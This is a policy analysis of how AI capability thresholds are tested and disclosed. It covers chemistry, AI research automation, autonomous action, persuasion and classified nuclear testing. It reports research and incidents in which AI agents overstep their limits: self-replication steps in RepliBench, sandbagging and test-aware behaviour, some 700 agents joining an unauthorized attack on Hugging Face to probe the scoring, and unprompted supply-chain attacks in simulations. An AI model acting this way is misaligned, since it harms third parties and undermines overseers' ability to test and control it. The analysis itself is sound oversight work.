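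The browser result is much closer to the threshold's wording than any biological test could be, because OpenAI could test the model on a real target of the kind the definition describes. But one browser and a few newly found flaws are not obviously "many" critical systems, and Irregular had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests, so OpenAI still had to judge whether the evidence was enough. The British government's Zero Energy result three months later gave the decision some independent support, despite that test's simplifications.

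In hacking, further testing turned "cannot rule out" into a positive finding within about a month. In biology, OpenAI has kept the High rating since July 2025, although public evidence still does not show a large gain for novices in the laboratory.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

This problem is harder for novel weapons because nobody can ethically test the whole process of making one. A developer needs evidence about nearly every stage to declare the threshold crossed, but can declare it uncrossed by pointing to one stage where the model still does badly. Honest evaluators working this way will lean towards "not crossed", however much the model improves at the other stages.

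Warning levels below the main threshold would tie consequences to things testers can measure, such as the time a model saves or the number of corrections an expert has to make. Suppose Anthropic had set such a level at ten working days saved. Mythos 5.2, which saved 15 days, would have crossed it, while Opus 5.5, which saved 8.4, would not. Anthropic could still have concluded that CB-2 was not close, but it would have had to take the step agreed for that level or explain why it had not.

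The Forum notes that several companies already use tiers so that safeguards begin well before the risk becomes intolerable. Microsoft's Medium level, for example, covers a model that gives an existing expert some help with a known threat. The Forum also names tasks that hold attackers back, including acquiring materials and troubleshooting a design, and a developer could set a warning level for each. OpenAI's November card contains an informal warning. The company writes that it is beginning to prepare for crossing the Critical threshold in biology and is developing four scenarios to study the threat.

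A warning level set at ten days is no more principled than one set at five or twenty. A model might also save weeks on steps that never stopped an attacker, and with new models arriving every few weeks, warnings could become routine. These are good reasons to attach only a light requirement to a warning level, such as a confidential notice or a further trial, and to save restrictions on release for stronger evidence. They are weaker reasons for having no warning level, because developers already act between thresholds and currently decide for themselves when to do so. The number should be chosen before the test results are known, preferably by someone other than the developer.

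### What an outsider can learn from a determination

A developer's declaration that its model has crossed a threshold is informative partly because it goes against the developer's commercial interests. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries on a product it wanted to sell, which suggests that its concern was real. A reputation for dangerous capabilities may attract some customers, but Epoch AI points out that developers have a reason to under-report or under-test to avoid extra safety work. A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold therefore deserves more scrutiny than a finding that it has.

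A High or CB-1 designation now gives little information about a particular new model, because both companies' recent flagships have one. A disclosure threshold at that level would cover nearly every major release from Anthropic and OpenAI. The open question now concerns Critical and CB-2, which are not interchangeable. A model that enables an expert to develop a novel threat could meet OpenAI's definition of Critical even if it could not replace the rare specialist described in CB-2.

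The companies also rate their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review determinations and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both bodies are part of OpenAI's own organisation. Outside testers can prompt changes to a product, as SecureBio did when it reported the missing refusals, but they do not decide the rating. Epoch would put more trust in third-party evaluations, and found that even the developers who gave the most detail had published too little for outsiders to do much more than take their word.

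The label is therefore less useful to a government than the results behind it, the definition in force at the time and the result that would have changed the decision. Officials would also need to hear about close calls. If developers had to report only whether a model had crossed CB-2, officials would have received a plain "no" for Mythos 5 in June, without the company's doubts or its warning about well-resourced actors.

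## Evidence on chemistry, AI research, autonomous action and persuasion

Bearman proposed widening the order to cover chemical weapons and the acceleration of AI research as well as biology. Other researchers worry about models that act without permission, or that are unusually good at changing people's minds. Before adding any of these to a threshold, an agency would need to know what the existing tests measure, how testers check success, how well a score predicts real harm, and whether publishing the tests would be risky.

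### Chemical weapons

Developers tend to test chemistry much less thoroughly than biology. To judge the risk of biological weapons, the developer of a model called Beam used tests of knowledge, agentic tasks and refusals, along with evidence about human uplift. For chemical weapons, it used WMDP-Chem, a public multiple-choice test (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Amazon used the same test for its Nova 2.0 Lite model (*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, 2026).

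WMDP-Chem has 408 multiple-choice questions related to obtaining and using chemical weapons or explosives. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes it as a proxy because it omits directly sensitive information. The answers are easy to check. Beam's developer used software to measure the probability the model assigned to each option. The model did not have to write anything, so it had no opportunity to refuse.

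The score is a poor guide to danger, though. The Beam report itself cautions that higher accuracy does not demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, an osint4cbrne newsletter essay about these tests, gives the expert baseline on WMDP-Chem as 43.3%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the experts beat chance by only about 18 points. A model that outscores them can recall many obscure facts, but someone trying to make a weapon might not need those facts.

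Other chemistry tests have different weaknesses. ChemBench contains more than 2,700 questions, but they cover general chemistry, including much that any student would learn. The best score listed on TakeOverBench's *Chemical weapons development* page is 66%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the page shows no update for 13 months. Amazon's second chemistry test covers 105 chemicals that experts classed as dangerous, safe or contested. A model must recognise a chemical from a picture of its structure, assess the hazard, decide whether to answer, and answer accurately if it does. This is a sensible test of a product, but like BioTIER it rewards refusals, so it is a poor basis for a capability threshold.

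The British government's UK AISI has a harder, private test of more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions, on topics including experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48%, compared with 38% on the institute's biology questions. By late 2025 the best models had far surpassed the experts in biology, and their chemistry scores were catching up quickly. On a subset of the questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the chemistry experts scored 38%. Every leading model the institute was then testing outperformed human experts at this kind of troubleshooting. Other AI models graded the answers, and the institute was still working on how to validate those graders.

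These results are better evidence than a multiple-choice score, but they still concern written answers. The institute gives protocols for chemistry experiments as an example of its longer tasks, but the three longer tasks for which it charted scores all involved biology. Nobody appears to have published a chemistry equivalent of the trial in which novices tried to grow cells and assemble DNA.

Evaluators concentrated on biology because, as osint4cbrne points out, a pathogen can spread by itself and could kill more people. OpenAI treats biological and chemical capability as one category and uses biological tests as the indicator for it. osint4cbrne argues that this works only while the two capabilities rise together, and that chemical weapons involve different materials, production methods and supply chains. The argument is right about where to set a threshold, because a biology score can't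 show how much chemical knowledge is too much. It is less convincing as a reason to expect chemical capability to surprise evaluators. The same general-purpose models have been improving at both subjects, so a large jump in biology would at least be a good reason to test chemistry.

Specialised tools are a bigger gap. In March 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on these weapons, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by its scientific advisers. The report discusses software that plans how to make a molecule and laboratories that people can operate remotely. It also describes a widely cited study in which researchers adapted a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity.

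Like biological design models, such tools fall outside any threshold based on question-and-answer tests. The advisers note that researchers have proposed "red-flag" tests to check whether biological design tools significantly help with the most harmful kinds of misuse. The advisers suggest that a similar approach may be relevant to chemistry. Evaluators would still have to design the chemistry tests and decide what result counts as a red flag.

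An agency would also have to choose between openness and realism. WMDP-Chem could be published because it leaves out the most sensitive material, but anyone can train a model on public questions and answers. UK AISI avoids this by keeping its questions private, and it withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. A chemical test that came closer to a real weapons project would be more informative, but a leak of its answer key would be more dangerous.

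### Automated AI research

Faster AI research could cause harm indirectly. If models speed up the development of better models, dangerous abilities in hacking or biology may arrive sooner, and governments would have less time to test for them and prepare. An agency therefore needs to measure the pace of research, but most existing tests measure skill at individual tasks.

Models have improved rapidly on those tests. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and checks whether it can reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. UK AISI reports that in late 2023 the best models could almost never complete software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they could complete more than 40% of them.

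METR measures time horizons at a 50% success rate, where AISI uses 80%, and has reached the same limit. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours. An agency with a threshold of 40 hours, a working week, could not have told whether the model had crossed it.

Longer tasks would fix that problem, but they wouldn't show how much faster research is going. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is accelerating AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. That seems right, because besides writing code, researchers have to choose which questions to pursue, wait for experiments to run and interpret the results. If writing code was never the main delay, a model that does it ten times faster may barely affect the date of the next breakthrough.

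In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which is based on its own work. According to the index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. Anthropic discloses that its own models made the ratings. The models might overrate Claude's part in a project or misjudge what makes research difficult. Outside researchers could check by rating a random sample of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings, but Anthropic would have to show them confidential work.

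The index also measures something different from the company's criterion for automated research, which is a sustained twofold speed-up. A simple calculation shows how the two might be related. If AI did a share *s* of the work in no time at all, and people did the rest at their old pace, the overall speed-up would be

1 / (1 − s)

With *s* at 26%, the speed-up is about 1.35, and it reaches 2 only when *s* is 50%. The true speed-up could be higher, since Claude presumably also speeds up work that people lead. It could be lower if people spend a lot of time checking Claude's work or if computing capacity is the real constraint. A reading of 26% is therefore compatible with a wide range of speed-ups and does not establish that Claude is roughly halfway to the criterion.

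Measuring the speed-up directly is harder because nobody knows how quickly Anthropic would have progressed without AI. The company may also have hired more people and bought more computers over the same period, which could also explain faster progress. It could randomly assign some projects to proceed without Claude, but a company in a competitive race would be reluctant to slow part of its research. Requiring the speed-up to be "sustained" adds a further delay. If it has to last six months before it counts, it will already have been shortening officials' preparation time for six months when they learn about it.

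An agency could ask for notice at a lower level of the index and accept some false alarms. It would first need a definition of "leading" that all developers use. Anthropic currently has no legal obligations that depend on this number. If a score of 30% triggered a government review, a company could stay below it by having an employee formally approve each step. The company would also have to count research done by models it keeps in-house.

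The reasons for secrecy here are mainly commercial. The questions in a research benchmark would not help anyone build a weapon, though developers could train models on them. The records needed to calculate an automation index would show competitors what a company is working on, which is a reason to give the records to officials in confidence and publish only the overall figure.

### Autonomous action

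The British government has also tested whether models have the skills to copy themselves to other computers, where their developers could not easily switch them off. RepliBench, the benchmark UK AISI built for this, has tasks covering four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new computers, and keeping it running there. The tasks include buying capacity from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

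On 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025 two leading models had success rates above 60%. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and to keep the copies running.

The tasks are simplified, and a model in the real world would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. Even if it had an independent 60% chance of completing each of the four stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Since the later stages are harder, the real chance was probably much lower. These results cover models released up to 2025, so they are a baseline for the models of late 2026 and no longer a good estimate of what the best of those models can do.

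RepliBench also measures only whether a model can do these things when told to. In the same report, published in December 2025, UK AISI said there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate themselves spontaneously. It also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Models could sandbag when instructed to. An automated monitor reviewed more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging on its own initiative, although in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently.

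### The Hugging Face incident

Seven months later, about 700 AI agents took part in an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted several days. OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents in a test of their hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated, but they found a way to communicate through a shared message board that nobody had approved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents joined the attack even though they had seen that the target was outside the scope of their task. They seem to have done so mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

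The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report and outside investigators published theirs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Even if OpenAI had been required to report incidents as soon as it knew about them, officials would still have heard about this one from Hugging Face first.

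The incident is stronger evidence than RepliBench in one respect, because it harmed a real company and so does not depend on how realistic a simulation was. It also happened during testing, before any release, so an access window that opens shortly before release could have come too late. But the agents were not trying to copy themselves, and a single event cannot show how often something similar would happen with another model, another task or fewer agents.

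METR could study the incident because OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research work on its premises for a total of six days. That was enough to establish much of what the agents did and wrote about it, but finding the cause would take more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar episodes. For the deepest investigations, developers could remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR also suggests that narrower investigations could come first to give the public the basic facts sooner.

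### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a model can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. A tester can establish a capability with a few successes. For example, a model that breaks into a network in three of ten attempts is able to break into that network. To establish that a model doesn't tend to do something, the tester has to rely on not having seen the behavior, which may only mean that the tests never included a situation that would prompt it.

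Even tests that put a model in the right situation can miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour never occurs in *n* independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs the rate could still be 1%, and a model with that rate would misbehave about 10,000 times in a million uses. UK AISI's 2,700 transcripts would imply an upper limit of roughly 0.1% for open reasoning about sandbagging, but only if the runs were independent and the monitor missed nothing. The institute acknowledges that models might be sandbagging in ways its monitor can't detect.

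A tendency also depends heavily on circumstances. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises tests that reduce a tendency to one average, because the average changes with the mix of situations the tester chose. Many tests also ask a model what it would do in an imaginary situation, which may differ from what it does with real tools.

Another difficulty is that the scale used for capabilities doesn't suit tendencies. More capability never makes a model worse at a task, so testers can use an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success rises with ability, like the one behind SecureBio's index. But a model can fail because it has either too much or too little of a tendency, such as willingness to take risks. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the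 most on average, at $15. An overly cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, which is worth only $5 on average.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*, and multiply two S-shaped curves together:

P = A × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − L))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(U − θ)))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, *a* is the steepness of the curves, and *A* is a scaling factor that makes the highest possible chance of success equal to 1. The chance is high between the two limits and falls on either side. If *U* is infinite, too much of the tendency never lowers the chance of success, and the formula becomes the ordinary curve for a capability.

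The method worked on the four tendencies the researchers tested. Estimates from one set of questions predicted how models behaved on others, and combining tendencies with capabilities improved the predictions. But the tendencies included preferences for red over blue and for company, and the researchers deliberately used easy multiple-choice questions. The October battery adds tendencies drawn from psychological work on AI. None of this comes close to predicting whether several hundred agents with hacking tools will decide together to ignore their instructions. Agents may behave differently in a group, so testing them one at a time could miss this behavior.

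In September 2026, AISI tested whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, without being asked. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The targets were simulated, and OpenAI's cyber filters were off.

This is useful evidence that the newer model is more likely to overstep in that situation. The 29.2% figure does not measure how often GPT-6 Astra attacks people's software in ordinary use, where the tasks and instructions are different and the filters are on. A threshold of 10%, for example, would apply only to that simulation. A developer could get below it by training the model to behave well there, so the exact scenarios should stay secret even if they contain nothing that would help an attacker.

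For autonomous action, an agency could set a capability threshold using tests such as RepliBench, and also ask developers to report unsanctioned behaviour when it happens, even if the model scores below the threshold. An agency that waited for a reliable benchmark of models' tendencies before asking for any disclosure would have ignored the clearest evidence so far.

### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion unusually well because they can ethically run the experiment on people. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, from the University of Oxford, the AI Security Institute and other institutions, first posted *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments.

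In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a randomly assigned AI model or person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included finalists and semi-finalists from major debating competitions, who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

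| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

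The fourth experiment measured behaviour through real donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Professional canvassers, recruited from a firm that had raised money for the charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. However, £1 that someone has just received is easier to give away than their savings.

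Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted its persuasive effect, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing inaccurate ones. Persuasiveness therefore depends partly on reply speed and length, which a provider can limit. A threshold based on the unrestricted model would cover a service that limits replies to 50 words, even if that service were no more persuasive than a good debater.

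The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A lasting shift of two points could still matter in a close election, but only if the AI had reached a large part of the electorate.

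It's therefore difficult to name a level at which persuasion becomes dangerous. General-purpose models are already more persuasive than human experts in text conversations, so a threshold at that level would probably cover most of the leading chatbots. Any higher number would be arbitrary. A chatbot that shifts opinion by two points in ten million conversations has more total influence than one that shifts it by 14 points in 100,000. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does, and that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid study.

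A persuasion score also doesn't show whether the ability will be put to good or bad use. The ability measured in the charity experiment could help a small charity compete with larger ones, or help a fraudster collect money for a fake one. Changing someone's mind usually isn't harmful in itself, unlike breaking into a computer system without permission.

Evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring than the experiments. UK AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In its randomised trials, people who looked up political issues with AI learned about as much as people who searched the internet, and both groups became less likely to believe misinformation. But those chatbots were answering questions, and a campaign that instructs a chatbot to persuade could have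 a very different effect.

Testing only the model that a developer releases would also miss what it can do after others train it further. An earlier AISI study of more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*, found that training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger did, and that small open models trained this way could rival much bigger ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

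A threshold might be workable for a narrower harm. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with the wrong objectives could influence the people who check it. Testers could measure how often a model persuades a trained reviewer to approve something the reviewer should reject. Officials could then choose a tolerable failure rate for a specific decision, which they can't do for persuasion in general.

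Persuasion tests don't need to be secret, since the questions and conversations contain nothing hazardous. An agency with a pool of participants could probably measure immediate effects within a 30-day access window, but it would have to wait months to learn how much of the effect remained.

### The domains compared

Autonomous action has two rows in this comparison because tests of what models can do and evidence of what they tend to do have different weaknesses.

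| | What testers measure | How they check success | How well it predicts harm | Need for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Knowledge, troubleshooting and refusals | Answer keys, or AI graders for open questions | Poorly, with no known laboratory trial of novices | Low for proxy questions, high for realistic tasks |
| Automated AI research | Length of tasks that models complete, and share of a company's research that AI leads | Task results, and ratings by the company's own models | Poorly, because neither measures the pace of progress | Mainly to protect company plans |
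| Autonomous action: ability | Separate steps towards self-replication | Completion of simplified tasks | Fairly well for single steps, poorly for the whole sequence | Moderate, for high-risk task details |
| Autonomous action: tendency | Unsanctioned behaviour in simulations and real incidents | Review of what agents did and wrote | Incidents are real harm, but their future rate is unknown | High for test scenarios, so that developers cannot train for them |
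| Persuasion | Changes in opinions and donations | Random assignment and a control group | Well for immediate effects, poorly for harm to society | Low |

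## Classified testing and the effects of secrecy

Governments guard knowledge about nuclear weapons more closely than almost any other kind. US officials with security clearances were testing AI models for nuclear risks two years before the executive order on cyber capabilities. The test results stayed secret, but the work led to a safeguard that a private company could use.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

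In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In this red-teaming, experts attacked the model to find ways that someone could misuse it to develop weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the pilot was to run through February 2025 and also cover the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

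Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The setting mattered because the officials' questions were sensitive too. Questions typed into the ordinary version of Claude would have passed through commercial servers, and a specialist who read them might have worked out which parts of building a bomb the government considers hard.

The company told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. It did not publish the findings, so outsiders could not tell whether either model had given a dangerous answer, or whether the newer one was worse.

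The tests did lead to a filter, which Anthropic has described in some detail. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and they used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

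Checking the classifier was harder, because the NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA, generated hundreds of artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent back the results. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled the harmful and harmless prompts correctly. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

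In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and the true false-alarm rate could be almost 4% even though none of those 80 were flagged. In real use, nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a 1% false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections.

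When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. Anthropic needed a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, to clear them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

The NNSA's list is good evidence that officials can turn secret knowledge into a safeguard without revealing it. It is weaker evidence for a classified disclosure threshold, because the published figures describe the filter rather than what Claude could do. Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, but they would learn only how to build a filter, not how their own models compare with Claude.

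Classified testing would also have less secret knowledge to draw on in biology than in nuclear weapons. Governments have kept much of the key knowledge for building nuclear weapons secret for decades, whereas most knowledge about viruses is in journals and university laboratories. SecureBio, a private organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test without secret knowledge. However, governments have intelligence about state weapons programmes and past plots, which a classified test could use to focus on the steps that have held attackers back.

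Even less is public about radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios in 2024 that testing whether AI could produce outputs that represent "nuclear or radiological risks" was a national security imperative. But Anthropic's published figures concern only nuclear weapons. The two kinds of weapon require different materials and skills, so a developer cannot assume that a reassuring result for nuclear weapons also applies to radiological ones.

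### What secrecy protects

A secret benchmark stays out of training data. OpenAI had to rebuild ExploitBench from newer flaws because GPT-6 Astra's training data might have included the old ones. An agency with unpublished tasks would face that problem much less often.

Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to aim just below the pass mark. If they knew that 60% on a biology test triggered a 30-day review, they could add refusals or limit training so that a model scored 59%. Secrecy would not stop this entirely, because the order's framework lets a developer ask whether an unfinished model is covered, and each answer reveals something about the mark. A company that knew only that the mark lay between 0 and 100, but could predict its own scores accurately, could narrow the range to about six points by asking about four well-chosen versions. Real companies could not predict their scores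 on a hidden test that well, but an agency should still limit how many versions of a model it will judge.

In biology, the strongest reason for secrecy is that an attacker could learn from the test. The answer key to a realistic test would contain solutions to the problems that stop most people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting biological safety tests calls this an information hazard. It also warns of attention hazards, in which a report makes people aware of a form of misuse they might not have considered.

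An agency doesn't need to classify every test to keep it secret. AISI and SecureBio keep test questions private without requiring a security clearance for everyone who sees them. Classification adds legal penalties for leaks and lets test writers use classified intelligence, but far fewer biologists can then help write or check the test.

### What secrecy costs

Outside researchers often find mistakes that the people who ran a test have missed. Epoch AI noticed that one of Anthropic's thresholds seemed to require a score of 125%, but it could do so only because Anthropic had published the numbers. A similar mistake in a classified benchmark could go unnoticed for years. If the answer key were wrong on a tenth of the questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 90%, so no competent model would reach a threshold of 92%. The agency would then take the low scores as evidence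 that the models lacked the dangerous capability.

Secrecy also makes planning difficult for developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the executive order sets no deadline for the government to answer a developer, and that a company can do little to challenge a designation when it cannot see the standard. It also considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls. A company deciding whether to volunteer therefore has to consider both a possible restriction on foreign sales and a review whose criteria it may not know.

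Secrecy may keep some companies from taking part. After officials told a handful of firms in August that the framework would not be published, Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears in the industry that companies left out of the briefing would know too little about the framework to opt in. That would be a serious failure for a voluntary scheme, which can only test the models that companies bring to it.

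Secrecy also prevents the public from telling whether officials have treated companies fairly. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that people could attribute an approval to political favour and suspect political motives when officials judge a model unsafe. Even a correct decision would then do little to reassure the public.

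### The government's reasons for withholding the framework

In August a White House official defended keeping the unclassified framework private, saying that the White House would not necessarily publicise something just because it was unclassified, The Next Web reported. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. That is a good reason to withhold the tests, but the framework is a separate document about how companies take part.

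The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records with certain exemptions, and then sued. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out what they were and why the government withheld them:

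| Records | Pages | Main reasons for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| The "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, and privileged deliberations |
| A May draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | Privileged deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same information-sharing law, and confidential business information |

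The government claimed that releasing the document could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out any part for publication. Some secrecy is understandable, because officials chose the trusted partners from confidential customer lists supplied by companies, and a list of everyone with early access to a powerful hacking model would be useful to thieves. But it is much harder to believe that no part of a seven-page description of a voluntary programme could be published safely.

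The national security exemption also seems to conflict with the official's remark in August, because it protects only properly classified information. Officials may have classified all or part of the framework after that remark, or the official may have been wrong. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

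None of the 60 pages appears to contain a benchmark task, and Protect Democracy had not asked for any. The strong case for keeping test questions secret therefore does little to justify withholding these records. An agency extending the threshold to biology would need to decide separately whether to disclose the tasks, the pass mark, the rules for taking part and the names of partners.

### The end of CAISSI's public reports

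Before the order, the main American source of official information about AI models was a small centre in the Commerce Department. The centre was called CAISI until 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tested models before release and published information about what they could do and how they compared.

In June, about a week after Trump signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter. The centre kept testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together, which did not explain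 why the reports had to stop.

If the halt was meant to last only until the framework was ready, it should have ended in August. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre was still not publishing its research, although members of Congress had begun asking why in August. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their models had been involved in cyberattacks. The centre's assessments might have helped outsiders judge how unusual those models were.

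The Defense Department has given a fuller reason for a similar decision, to remove years of public reports from its weapons-testing office's website. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses. The same worry could apply to AI evaluations, since a series of harmless-looking results might show which models are best at a dangerous task. But Congress has historically used the weapons reports to decide what to fund. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, who told Military Times that without the reports Congress "has a lot less information to work with".

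The argument about combining reports supports delaying some results or leaving out some details, but not withholding everything, particularly about commercial models that millions of people can already try.

### Ways to keep only part of a test secret

AISI already publishes its methods while keeping its tasks private. Its report on the Zero Energy cyber range described the simulated company, the missing defences and AISI's own misconfiguration. Readers could use these details to decide how far to discount the result, but an attacker would learn almost nothing from them about how to solve the range.

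Homeland Security News Wire takes a similar position on the American framework. It accepts that details which could help someone carry out a cyberattack should stay secret, but wants the government to publish its criteria and its definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art". The case for publishing the pass mark is mixed, because doing so would help companies both plan for it and evade it. Officials could keep the pass mark secret but deposit it with a congressional committee before testing begins, so that they could not change it after seeing an inconvenient result.

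An agency could give a few outside evaluators security clearances to examine the tasks themselves. They could check the answer key, repeat some of the tests and publish a short conclusion about whether the benchmark measures what officials claim. They would need complete records of what the models did, because an AI agent can make a huge mistake and still reach the right result, as the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press.

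Cleared evaluators would still depend on the agency that gave them access, which could choose sympathetic people or withdraw access after a critical finding. Publishing the evaluators' names and letting them record disagreement would help, though readers would still have to take much of what they wrote on trust. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies agreed under the White House accord to hire auditors by the end of 2026. Those auditors would depend instead on the developers whose models they were checking.

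The Frontier Model Forum has worked out the most detailed division for biology. Its three reporting tiers came from discussions with experts and its member companies, and it describes them as preliminary:

| Tier | Who sees the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, models tested, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full accounts of how an attack might happen, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of results |
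| Private | The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, national security agencies | Ways to exploit a particular model, training data and private test sets |

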